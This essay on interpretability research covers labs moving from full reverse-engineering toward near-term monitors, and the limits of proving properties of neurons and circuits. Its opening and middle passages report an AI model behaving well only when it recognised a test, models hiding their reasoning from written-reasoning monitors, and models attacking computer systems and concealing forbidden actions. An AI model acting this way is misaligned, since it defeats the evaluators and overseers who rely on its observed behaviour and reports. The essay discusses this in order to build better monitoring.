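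The team was also attracted by problems it could work on immediately. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a list of numbers associated with this recognition. When they subtracted these numbers from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This required only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The shared stream that makes contracts so difficult probably helped, because a change in one place can reach every later layer.

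Google DeepMind describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It does not call the goal impossible or useless, but says an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is more pessimistic about proofs. In *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees some people want.

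Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

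Much of the explanation is urgency. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch less. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team's tools already help monitor models in use, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

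Neither announcement refutes Goodfire's essay. A laboratory that needs a monitor next month may reasonably stop looking for a full explanation, even if one exists. Arora's and Cammarata's results are also relevant to some of Google DeepMind's complaints, because a researcher who works with the original neurons avoids an autoencoder's errors. But even if most neurons are readable, researchers may still be unable to prove much about them.

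### What a proof about a readable part would say

Suppose an auditor labels a neuron "active when the text is about the Titanic". To prove the label correct, someone would have to define "about the Titanic" exactly, then show that the label holds for every possible text, including poems, misspellings and stories about other ships. The neuron can be described exactly using its weights, but that only restates the arithmetic. RTLREX can connect a readable description to an exact one because "a times b" is both.

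A label that is usually right may be enough for a monitor, because testers can estimate how often it is wrong on the kind of text they expect, and a second monitor may catch what the first one misses. But a proof that relies on the label being right for every input fails if there is one exception.

The circuit for quotation marks is closer to a part with a contract, because its job concerns exact symbols. An engineer could require the model to score a single closing mark above a double one for every text of up to 200 tokens whose last open quotation began with a single mark. To prove this, the engineer would need to show that the circuit gives the single mark a lead too large for the rest of the model to cancel. Because there are so few connections, the engineer would have far fewer outside influences to bound than in an ordinary transformer.

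Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing the rest of the network at average values, so they have not proved a contract of this kind. The nearest result for a language model is probably the set of bounds for individual layers of the story-writing model. An attempt to prove the corresponding contract for the bracket circuit should fail and produce a long list as a counterexample. An engineer could then limit the contract to short lists and check separately that the model never receives longer ones.
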